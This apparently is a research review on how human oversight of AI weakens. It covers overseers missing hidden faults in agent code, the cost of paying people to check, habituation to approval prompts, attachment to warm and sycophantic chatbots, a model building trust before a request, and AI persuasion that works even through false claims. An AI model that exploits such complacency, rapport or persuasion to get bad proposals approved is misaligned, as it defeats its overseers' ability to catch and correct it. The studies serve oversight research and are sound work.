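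The same researchers then ran a controlled study with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the automatic checks in another, and passed them despite a hidden fault in the remaining one. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

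Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant said this made him suspect a trap. About 92% went beyond the compulsory checks in both rounds, but they recognised the fault more often in the second. Overseers who learn about their own mistakes can therefore improve, at least within one session of six tasks, most of which contained a fault.

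One comparison suggests that a single success can make people relax. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of hidden faults before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

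Participants rated their confidence in 43 of the cases where they had failed to fix a hidden fault, and in 34 of those they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer could not have spotted the failures by asking people how confident they were, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to when they need a break or a replacement.

### The cost of careful checking

An overseer who is alert and reads every word may still decide that careful checking is not worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that as an AI's errors become rarer, employers have to pay more to motivate people to look for them. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the school, summarises their argument.

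A simple model, which is an illustration and not Bastani and Cachon's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose that careful checking costs an overseer effort that he values at $20 a day. On a fraction p of days the AI proposes something harmful, and he catches it only if he checks. His employer cannot see whether he checks, so she pays him a bonus B for every day that ends without harm. If he checks, he always earns the bonus. If he doesn't, he still earns it on all the days when the AI proposed nothing harmful. Checking is worth his while only if

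B − 20 ≥ (1 − p)B, which means B ≥ 20/p.

A $100 bonus is enough if the AI proposes something harmful on one day in five, but if it does so on one day in a hundred, the employer must pay a $2,000 bonus every day to get the same amount of checking.

According to Bastani and Cachon, a rational employer may then delay using the better AI, do without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

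The argument is theoretical, and many overseers have reasons to check besides a bonus. A developer whose own files are at risk would bear some of the loss, and a doctor may feel a professional duty to check. Bastani and Cachon answer that professional norms alone are not enough to keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for detecting lapses, could also make it much cheaper to motivate careful checking. In the model above, the employer could plant an error on one day in five and pay the overseer $100 whenever he caught it. This would cost the employer an average of $20 a day and give the overseer enough reason to check, provided that he could not tell planted errors from real ones.

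### A new overseer with the same prompts

Replacing the overseer would not solve the incentive problem, because a newcomer would be paid the same and see errors just as rarely. Rotation should help more with habituation, though perhaps not for long. If people habituate to approval prompts as quickly as they did to the warnings in the scanner, a new overseer each week would pay noticeably closer attention for about one day. If an agent sends hundreds of prompts per session, that might shrink to less than a morning. These estimates are extrapolated from eye movements, and Vance and colleagues did not test replacing habituated people with new ones.

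Some newcomers will also arrive already habituated. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, in which participants remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk had changed. An employer who wants a fresh overseer would have to find someone who has done little of this work and may be worse at it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

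Changing the prompt's appearance is easier than replacing the overseer, and it keeps his knowledge. Even small changes may help. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, people ignored a security message less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions. But researchers in these experiments followed people for no more than three weeks, and a new layout does not make an obscure command easier to understand.

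Another option is to send fewer prompts. Users can tell many agents always to allow certain actions, but this widens what the agent may do unchecked. A system could instead ask only about risky actions. A larger share of prompts would then deserve refusal, which would reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, describes this as the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and says that no product had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode is similar, but a second model approves or blocks most risky actions instead of asking the user. None of these changes would stop an overseer from becoming attached to the AI.

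## Rapport with an AI over a week and over a month

Rapport would weaken oversight only if overseers grew attached to the AI over many conversations and that attachment changed which proposals they approved. The best evidence on whether people grow attached comes from a four-week trial with about 2,000 people. The evidence on whether attachment changes approvals is little more than a seven-day study of 22 people, who each received one request from a language model and one from a human.

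### Five strengths of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. In a trial of 21 sessions over four weeks, participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed until the last day.

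Each participant talked to one of five versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. Replies from the warmest version contained jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of personal experience, and signs of interest in the relationship. Replies from the coldest version were formal and impersonal.

Kirk and colleagues created these versions with a steering vector, rather than by instructing the model to be warm or cold. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many stages before it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which can be added to the model's own at one of those stages. To train theirs, the researchers had AI models write thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. Adding the vector made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made distant replies more likely. The five versions had the full vector added, half added,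 no change, half subtracted, and the full vector subtracted.

This method kept each participant on the same dose for a month, whereas users can often talk a model out of a written instruction. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style in mid-conversation, models following written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models moved less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent.

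Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting slightly colder than any in the trial to 89% at one slightly warmer than any in the trial. Participants who became fond of a warm version may therefore have been responding to its friendliness or to its agreement with them. The difference matters for oversight because an AI that agrees with its overseer might drop a bad proposal as soon as he objects, or might assure him that a hasty approval was sound.

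Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about their emotional and personal wellbeing and the other half to debate UK policy. They randomised the model's memory too, so that half of the participants had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations and the rest had one that started afresh every day. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with the model and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

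### Liking and attachment

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking (how pleasant people find the conversations) from wanting (the desire to continue them). Participants rated the conversations every day and their attachment every Friday, on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| Rating | Average advantage of the warm versions | Change over the month |
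|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 points (not significant) | Steady |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 points | Rose in all versions, faster in warm ones |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points | Fell in all versions, faster in warm ones |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 points | Steady from the first weekly survey |

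The warm versions' advantage in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people getting used to the cold versions rather than getting bored with the warm ones.

A warm AI is most appealing in the first conversation, which complicates the case for rotating overseers. If the advantage starts at 11 points for every newcomer and falls in a straight line, overseers who change every week would experience an average advantage of about 10 points, compared with about 7 for those who stay for the month. Rotation would make matters worse if approval depended on how engaging the AI is, but would help if approval depended on an attachment that takes weeks to grow.

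The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than it looks in the table. Participants' agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, but most of the rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays participants knew they would be back on Monday, whereas on the fourth they were losing daily access for good. They may have been just as attached after one week but had less reason to be sad. This could also explain why sadness rose faster with the warm versions, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

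Participants' view of the AI did not change detectably after the first weekly survey. By then they had talked to it five times, and those with a warm version already saw it as considerably more like a friend than those with a cold version did, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. If this view affects approval, monthly rotation would come too late to prevent that, and weekly rotation might also be too late.

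People also varied a good deal. Kirk and colleagues classified each participant by whether liking and sadness at the end of the week rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and both fell for 18%. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. An average over all overseers could hide such a minority.

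Engagement and attachment were highest with half the steering vector and lower with all of it, perhaps because people find an AI off-putting when it displays too much emotion. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as Llama with a little over a quarter of the vector added. An overseer may therefore already work with an AI whose warmth is close to the level that produced the most engagement and attachment, even if nobody designed it as a companion.

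A smaller study of commercial products, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, and the other 60 to carry on as usual. They report that attachment rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. That figure probably overstates what an overseer would experience, because the researchers deliberately recruited lonely people and suggested, among other activities, trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI. A quarter of the participants also dropped out.

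Repeated conversations alone may do little to build rapport. *Private Etymology* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks, and concludes that repeated use does not automatically lead to a relationship, because a chatbot can become predictable or repetitive. That study predates today's language models. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) summarises an earlier month-long experiment by Bickmore and Picard, in which behaviour designed to build a relationship affected how much people liked and trusted a computer character and whether they wanted to continue with it. These results fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that an AI's manner matters as well as the number of conversations.

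The topic of conversation also makes a difference. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Warmth added only 2.7 points. Reliance here meant wanting to consult the AI between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. Some of the gap between topics may exist because people can follow advice about sleep or a quarrel the same day, while a debate about UK policy seldom produces advice like that. But the result suggests that employers worried about rapport should look at what overseers and the AI talk about, as well as at the AI's tone.

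### One conversation or a month of them

People may say they will miss an AI because they think the researchers expect it. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Participants received a fixed payment, so those who stayed were not paid for the extra time. Even so, 44% stayed. Their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 for those who left.

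Some people would say goodbye to any chatbot out of politeness, so the comparison with the single-session trial matters. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session (odds ratio 2.02), but the share of people who did so less than doubled. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that odds ratio implies about 28% did after one session.

The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who disliked the AI may also have left the longer trial early, but too few left to explain much of the difference. Even if none of them would have said goodbye, the rate after a month would still have been 40%. A month of contact probably made people more likely to say goodbye, though the comparison cannot show whether this took three sessions or twenty.

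It is less clear that a goodbye expresses affection. People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm version of the AI, but the rate was also raised for the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of curiosity, or because they hoped for a friendlier ending than they got.

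The single-session trial also tested whether one conversation has lasting effects. After a month of conversations, people with a warm version of the AI were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those with a cold one, and their belief that AI systems are conscious was 4.9 points stronger. Neither difference was detectable a month after a single conversation. This supports keeping tenure short, because the effects of a brief acquaintance seem to fade without further contact. It also means that an overseer who has spent a month with a warm AI may bring changed beliefs about AI in general to the next one, and moving him between AIs would not remove them.

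For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and told some of them to discuss personal topics. According to the paper's full title, emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it. This may be relevant to overseers, who rarely choose the AI they work with.

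### An AI that remembers

The results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that erasing an AI's memory of its overseer, so that an employer could keep the experienced person, would do little to reduce rapport. Participants easily noticed whether the AI had a memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose model had summaries gave an average rating of 84, and those whose model had none gave 33. But memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI. It moved their view of the AI only 3 points towards "friend", about a fifth of the effect of warmth.

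Warmth could also make people believe that a model had a memory when it did not. Among participants whose model had no access to earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than those with a cold one. The researchers could not erase the participants' own memory of those conversations.

People can feel increasingly understood by an AI that doesn't remember their earlier conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Most discussed personal topics every other day with an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, or one that challenged them, while a control group used no AI. The three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison separates agreement from friendliness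 better than the steering vector does. The system deleted the history after each conversation, yet participants felt increasingly understood by both the agreeable and the neutral AI, with a steeper increase for the agreeable one.

This conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that perceived understanding fell over the month. The questions may partly explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts, and people could stop believing that the AI was aware of their thoughts while still feeling understood. The countries, topics and models also differed. Both trials found that the AI's memory is not essential. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over several sessions, participants also rated the chatbot as increasingly competent over time, whether or not it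 had a memory.

Other research suggests that memory does matter. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), people rated a humanoid robot head as warmer and more trustworthy when it remembered them, with medium-sized effects (0.56 and 0.62 standard deviations). Overall, 63% preferred the version with memory, which was not a significant majority. Students who used an AI coach in *GROW* (2026) said they trusted it because it remembered their goals and followed up on them. When that trust broke down, they did not complain that the coach lacked warmth.

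The tasks may explain the difference. The students worked towards the same goals over time, so a coach that forgot them was worse at its job. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants chose from a menu of 25 topics and could discuss something new each day, so the AI had less use for its memory. Overseeing an AI is probably more like coaching. An AI that recalls why its overseer rejected last week's proposal can make a better one today, and the overseer may trust it more as a result. Erasing its memory would then remove both some of the rapport and some of the useful knowledge.

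### A request on the seventh day

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a language model can build trust and then use it in romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks befriending people online before persuading them to put money into fake investments. The researchers enrolled 32 people, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how relationships form online. Ten withdrew, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study, leaving 22.

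Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days and spent at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers presented both partners as people, but one was a language model with an invented life story. Both partners followed a similar plan for building a friendship. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app.

About 46% of the 22 participants (roughly ten people) installed the model's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. Participants also reported more trust in the model than in the human, averaged over several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection. It was not statistically significant for reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, which is perhaps the kind of trust that matters most to an overseer.

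The difference in installations is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each participant received both requests, so the relevant evidence comes from people who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six installed only the model's and none installed only the human's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. That figure rises to 7% if only three people installed both apps, and to 18% if nobody did, which would make the split ten to four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not report how many people agreed to both requests.

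The partners also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each for a different reason, and some participants may have wanted a productivity app more. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so people may also have agreed because they trusted the university. That trust would raise the figures for both partners but would not explain the gap between them.

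Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model rather than the human. The model may have been better company, but it was also designed to answer promptly and restart conversations that had gone quiet, while the human partners took part as one of their duties at work. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a more likeable partner from the effect of more conversation.

Unlike these participants, an overseer knows that he is dealing with an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in online exchanges designed to create closeness. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. People may therefore trust an openly artificial partner less than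 Gressel and colleagues' participants trusted theirs. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of Gressel and colleagues' 22 participants identified it correctly, though hindsight must have helped.

The study's main gap on rotation is that nobody received the request on the first day. If 40% of participants would have installed the model's app after one conversation, the following six days added very little, and replacing participants every day would hardly have reduced installations. If only 5% would have agreed on the first day, rotation could have prevented most installations. The study is compatible with both possibilities because it compares a model with a human after a week and does not measure how compliance changes within the week.

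### When someone else makes the demand

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust. They then had to pass the conversation to senior staff, who made the financial demand. The target continued to believe that he was talking to the same person. Of the 145 interviewees, 127 described systematic handovers of this kind.

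Trust-building and exploitation therefore happen at different times and are often carried out by different people. This is a problem for an employer who judges an AI by its record. The early conversations are friendly and unobjectionable, so a reviewer who reads the first three weeks of messages may find no warning of what comes in the fourth. Gressel and colleagues found a similar problem with automated filters. They ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated conversations from the trust-building stage, and the filters did not correctly identify any as fraud. The few conversations they flagged contained harmless remarks that the filters had misclassified.

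The handover also makes tenure harder to define. The senior operator has no history with the target, yet he benefits from all the trust his colleague has built, because the target trusts the invented person. An overseer might similarly keep trusting an assistant when a company replaces the model behind it but keeps its name and manner, even though his tenure with the new model would strictly be zero. He could also extend his trust to a system he knows is different, if an assistant he has talked to for a month recommends another agent's proposal.

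A new overseer would not share that history, so rotating people is a more robust defence here than changing the AI, unless the previous overseer vouches for the assistant. The interviews only partly support this reasoning. They show that criminals use handovers because the final stage requires skill, but not how much trust is lost when the operator changes. In the seven-day experiment, the partner who built the friendship also made the request, so it did not test a handover.

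### From attachment to approval

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Gressel and colleagues measured whether rapport makes overseers approve something they should reject. Their outcomes included installing a harmless app at a partner's request and feeling sad when a conversation ended, neither of which is a mistake. Gausen's team at the AI Security Institute treats relationship-seeking as a separate capability from persuasion, which it defines as a model's ability to convince people to adopt beliefs or take actions.

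The helpfulness ratings also give some reason to think that people separate how much they like an AI from how useful they find it. Participants found the warm versions more engaging, felt better understood by them and saw them more as friends, but rated them no more helpful than the cold ones. An overseer might likewise enjoy an AI's company and still judge its proposals on their merits. However, people can rate an assistant's general usefulness accurately and still miss a fault in a particular piece of work, especially if liking the assistant makes them read less closely.

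Kirk and colleagues collected data that could show whether attached participants are easier to persuade. Every week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers reserved those results for a separate paper, which a search in October 2026 did not find. The results would be only indirect evidence about false approvals, because donating to charity is a different decision.

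In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants with the agreeable AI reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than those with the neutral or challenging one. These intentions did not grow over the three weeks, even though the feeling of being understood did. If overseers respond in the same way, an agreeable AI would influence a newcomer about as much as a veteran, and rotation would do little to reduce that influence. The researchers recorded what people intended to do and did not check whether the advice was good.

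People can also trust an AI more without behaving very differently. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of chatbots that coached people to exercise more. Participants trusted an empathetic version more than a plain one, and their opinion of the chatbots improved modestly with repeated use. The differences in step counts and in willingness to follow the advice were weaker. Eighteen participants did not complete the six weeks.

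The experiment whose task most resembles an overseer's decision lasted only one session. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood defences in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, and participants decided again. Everyone received the same arguments, but some participants received them with praise and emojis, some with explanations tailored to their job or hobbies, some with both, and some with neither.

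Warmth alone and tailored explanations alone each made the assistant less persuasive than the plain version, as measured by how far it changed people's confidence. The two together made it no more persuasive than the plain version. People's decisions did not detectably differ between versions. With every version, most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

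This is evidence against the assumption that a friendly tone wins approval. It is weaker evidence about rapport, because a few emojis in one conversation do not create a relationship, and participants who met such a tone for the first time may have found it insincere. The assistant was also arguing for rejection, whereas an overseer has to resist an AI that argues for its own proposal. Yazan and colleagues wrote the scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, so no participant could wrongly approve a budget.

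## Whether an AI's persuasion grows over repeated conversations

The main reason to rotate the overseers of a persuasive AI is Gausen's claim that an AI's influence can increase over repeated exposure. The trials of attachment do not test this claim directly. Persuasion experiments could, but most include only one conversation per person.

Such experiments can show that an effect persists, meaning that it is still measurable some time after the conversation that caused it. An effect accumulates if further conversations add to it. Suppose one conversation moves an overseer 10 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and half of the shift remains a week later. If every weekly conversation adds another 10 points, his total shift is 10 points after the first, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, approaching 20. If each conversation adds g points and a fraction r of the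 shift remains by the next, the total approaches g/(1 − r). But the second conversation might only return him to 10 points, because he has heard the arguments before. In both cases, half of the first shift remains after a week, but influence accumulates only if later conversations move him beyond 10 points.

Overseers usually judge a new proposal each time. If the AI's persuasion grew over repeated conversations, they would become more likely to approve a bad proposal the longer they served. To detect that, researchers have to compare the decisions of overseers with different tenures.

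### Ten questions with the same partner

The best evidence on how persuasion changes with repetition comes from a quiz that people finished in one sitting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version).

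For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

People who worked alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did. It rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78% when a human did. Overall, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6).

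A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with about 360 quiz takers. It had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the types of question that appeared in both experiments. DeepSeek's overall lead of 3 points could have been due to chance, but its lead of 6.5 points when arguing for wrong answers probably was not.

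Both models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. The table shows the trends in compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for.

| Compliance, in percentage points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over humans on the first question | About 13 | About 7 | – |
| Change per further question | −1.0 | −0.8 | No significant change |
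| Change when arguing for the wrong answer | −1.58 | −1.29 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Change when arguing for the right answer | −0.45 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |

If the trends are linear, Claude's lead had shrunk to about 4 points by the tenth question and DeepSeek's had disappeared. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, it succeeded about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth. Quiz takers had become harder to mislead, but 39% is still above the 30% of questions that people got wrong on their own.

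Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, which weakens it, but the same pattern appeared with two models, so a fluke is less likely. The quiz cannot show whether the effect persists, because nobody tested the participants again later, or whether it accumulates between sessions, because each participant had only one session.

### Why the models lost ground

Ordinary tiredness does not explain the decline, because it should also have affected people with human partners. Some quiz takers paired with Claude may have started to skim, since it wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders wrote about 14. But skimming should weaken good and bad advice alike, and the decline was clear only for wrong answers.

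The models may also have become repetitive, though Liu and colleagues found little sign of this in their vocabulary. Claude's range of words stayed steady, and the share of words that a persuader had already used rose faster for humans than for either model. But when the researchers used a newer Claude model to count repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices, it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans. Quiz takers could have noticed such patterns and begun to distrust them, but the researchers did not test this.

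The best-supported explanation is that people caught the AI arguing for something they knew to be wrong. The researchers looked for cases where a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer after the persuader had argued against it. After such a case, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek, but it hardly changed with human persuaders (60.0% to 59.1%).

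Part of this drop would have happened anyway. In a ten-question quiz, the questions after any dividing point come on average five places later than those before it, so a steady decline of one point per question would account for about 5 points of Claude's 12-point drop. Sceptical people also tend to catch the AI's mistakes early, so they contribute more of the later answers. But sceptics should resist human persuaders too, and human persuaders had no similar drop. Quiz takers may have forgiven a person's short, hesitant mistake more readily than an AI's mistake in a confident paragraph.

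Confident wording may also explain some of Claude's initial advantage. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and in the researchers' statistical model, these words account for about 1.5 points of its lead. This is weak evidence about the cause, because DeepSeek used such words even more often and persuaded less.

If people became harder to persuade because they caught the AI arguing for wrong answers, the result may not carry over to oversight. The AI argued for the wrong answer on half of the questions, so a typical quiz taker had five chances to catch it. An overseer whose AI makes one bad proposal in every 20 might not recognise it, and could easily become complacent before having a reason to be suspicious.

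It is also unclear whether the quiz takers learned to recognise bad advice or became readier to reject any advice. The small decline for right answers could be due to chance, in which case they got better at telling good advice from bad. If the decline is real, part of the change was a greater readiness to reject any advice.

### Newer models and effects that last

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 are now old models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, between October 2025 and May 2026. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the partner argued for a position on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

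The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than a neutral conversation did. They beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a human's. In the fourth experiment, people with an AI partner gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who talked to a canvasser.

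Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it supplied. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but only 12 when limited to human length and speed. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion across the different kinds of persuader (R² = 0.89), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI also used fewer words like "absolutely" than its human rivals, which is evidence against confidence as a general explanation.

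Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Quiz takers grew more resistant after recognising a wrong answer, but people in the policy debates mostly could not recognise false claims, so they had little reason to lose trust. Overseers who cannot check a proposal themselves are in a similar position and may not develop the quiz takers' resistance.

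These experiments give good evidence about how long persuasion lasts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants, typically ten months after their conversation about policy. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision, made about four and a half months after the first.

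About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore lasted for most of a year. For an overseer who talks to an AI every day, how much lasts until the next day would be more relevant. Earlier studies of conversations with AI, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), followed up after one or two months, which is also too late to measure that.

Many participants in the policy experiments took part in several sessions, but the experiments did not test whether an AI's persuasion grows over repeated conversations. Each session in an experiment covered a different issue, and the software reassigned partners each time, so people did not build up a history with one AI. The main analysis adjusts for how many conversations each person had already had, but does not estimate whether the AI's effect grew with that number. The data are public, so other researchers could check.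 Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) covered a single shopping session, but notes that repeated contact could make an AI more persuasive by building trust or less persuasive by making customers sceptical.

### The same topic for four weeks

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right design. Its dataset contains 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and language models, from four weekly sessions in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation) and the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large) throughout. Each session had ten exchanges.

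Participants rated their trust in language models before each conversation. Afterwards they reported, on a scale up to 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

The paper describes the dataset but does not report how opinion, conviction or trust changed from week to week. Carrillo and colleagues show that the trust questions measured the same thing in all four weeks, so comparing trust scores across weeks would be meaningful. Anyone can make that comparison, because the ratings are public.

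The other ratings would be harder to interpret. In the third week, "initial arguments" could mean the views a participant held at the start of the study or those he brought to that session. If the AI had persuaded him in the first week, he might report strong conviction in the third because he was now defending the AI's view. The rating of changed opinions does not record direction, so four moderate changes could add up to a large shift or cancel out. In one sample record, a participant was 100% convinced of the initial arguments and rated the change of opinion at 50.

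Talk2AI also has no control group that answered the questions without talking to an AI, or that talked to one about something else. A trend over the four weeks could come from the news, from repeatedly answering the same questions, or from having to defend a position. The researchers assigned the models at random, so a difference in trend between two models would be better evidence, though only about how much influence those models have relative to each other.

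The researchers gave the models no particular position to promote, but instructed them to point out fallacies in the user's first argument and not to let the user change the subject. On-screen cards encouraged the user to challenge the AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 remained in the final dataset. People who disliked arguing with an AI probably left, so those who stayed may be unusually receptive.

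*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study of conversations about fake news, reports that people's agreement with the AI during the conversations rose from 20.9% in the first week to 28.5% four weeks later. The measure of their independent thinking stayed around 7%. Most of the increase in agreement occurred by the second week, and the later change was not statistically significant.

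The AI's influence seems to have grown over the month, and the researchers suggest that people may have come to rely on it too much. But it is sensible to agree more often with an AI that is usually right about fake news. Showing that people had become easier to mislead would have required some conversations in which the AI was wrong, at both the beginning and the end of the month.

*Tailored to you*, the five-day study that found rising ratings of competence, also tested overreliance. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the researchers recorded whether they accepted impossible suggestions from the AI. Accepting such suggestions resembles false approval much more than a rating of closeness does. However, participants took the test only after the fifth session, so it cannot show whether they had become more accepting since the first.

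### Checking the AI's answers

People who check an AI can also become more convinced that it is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final estimates. Half of the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

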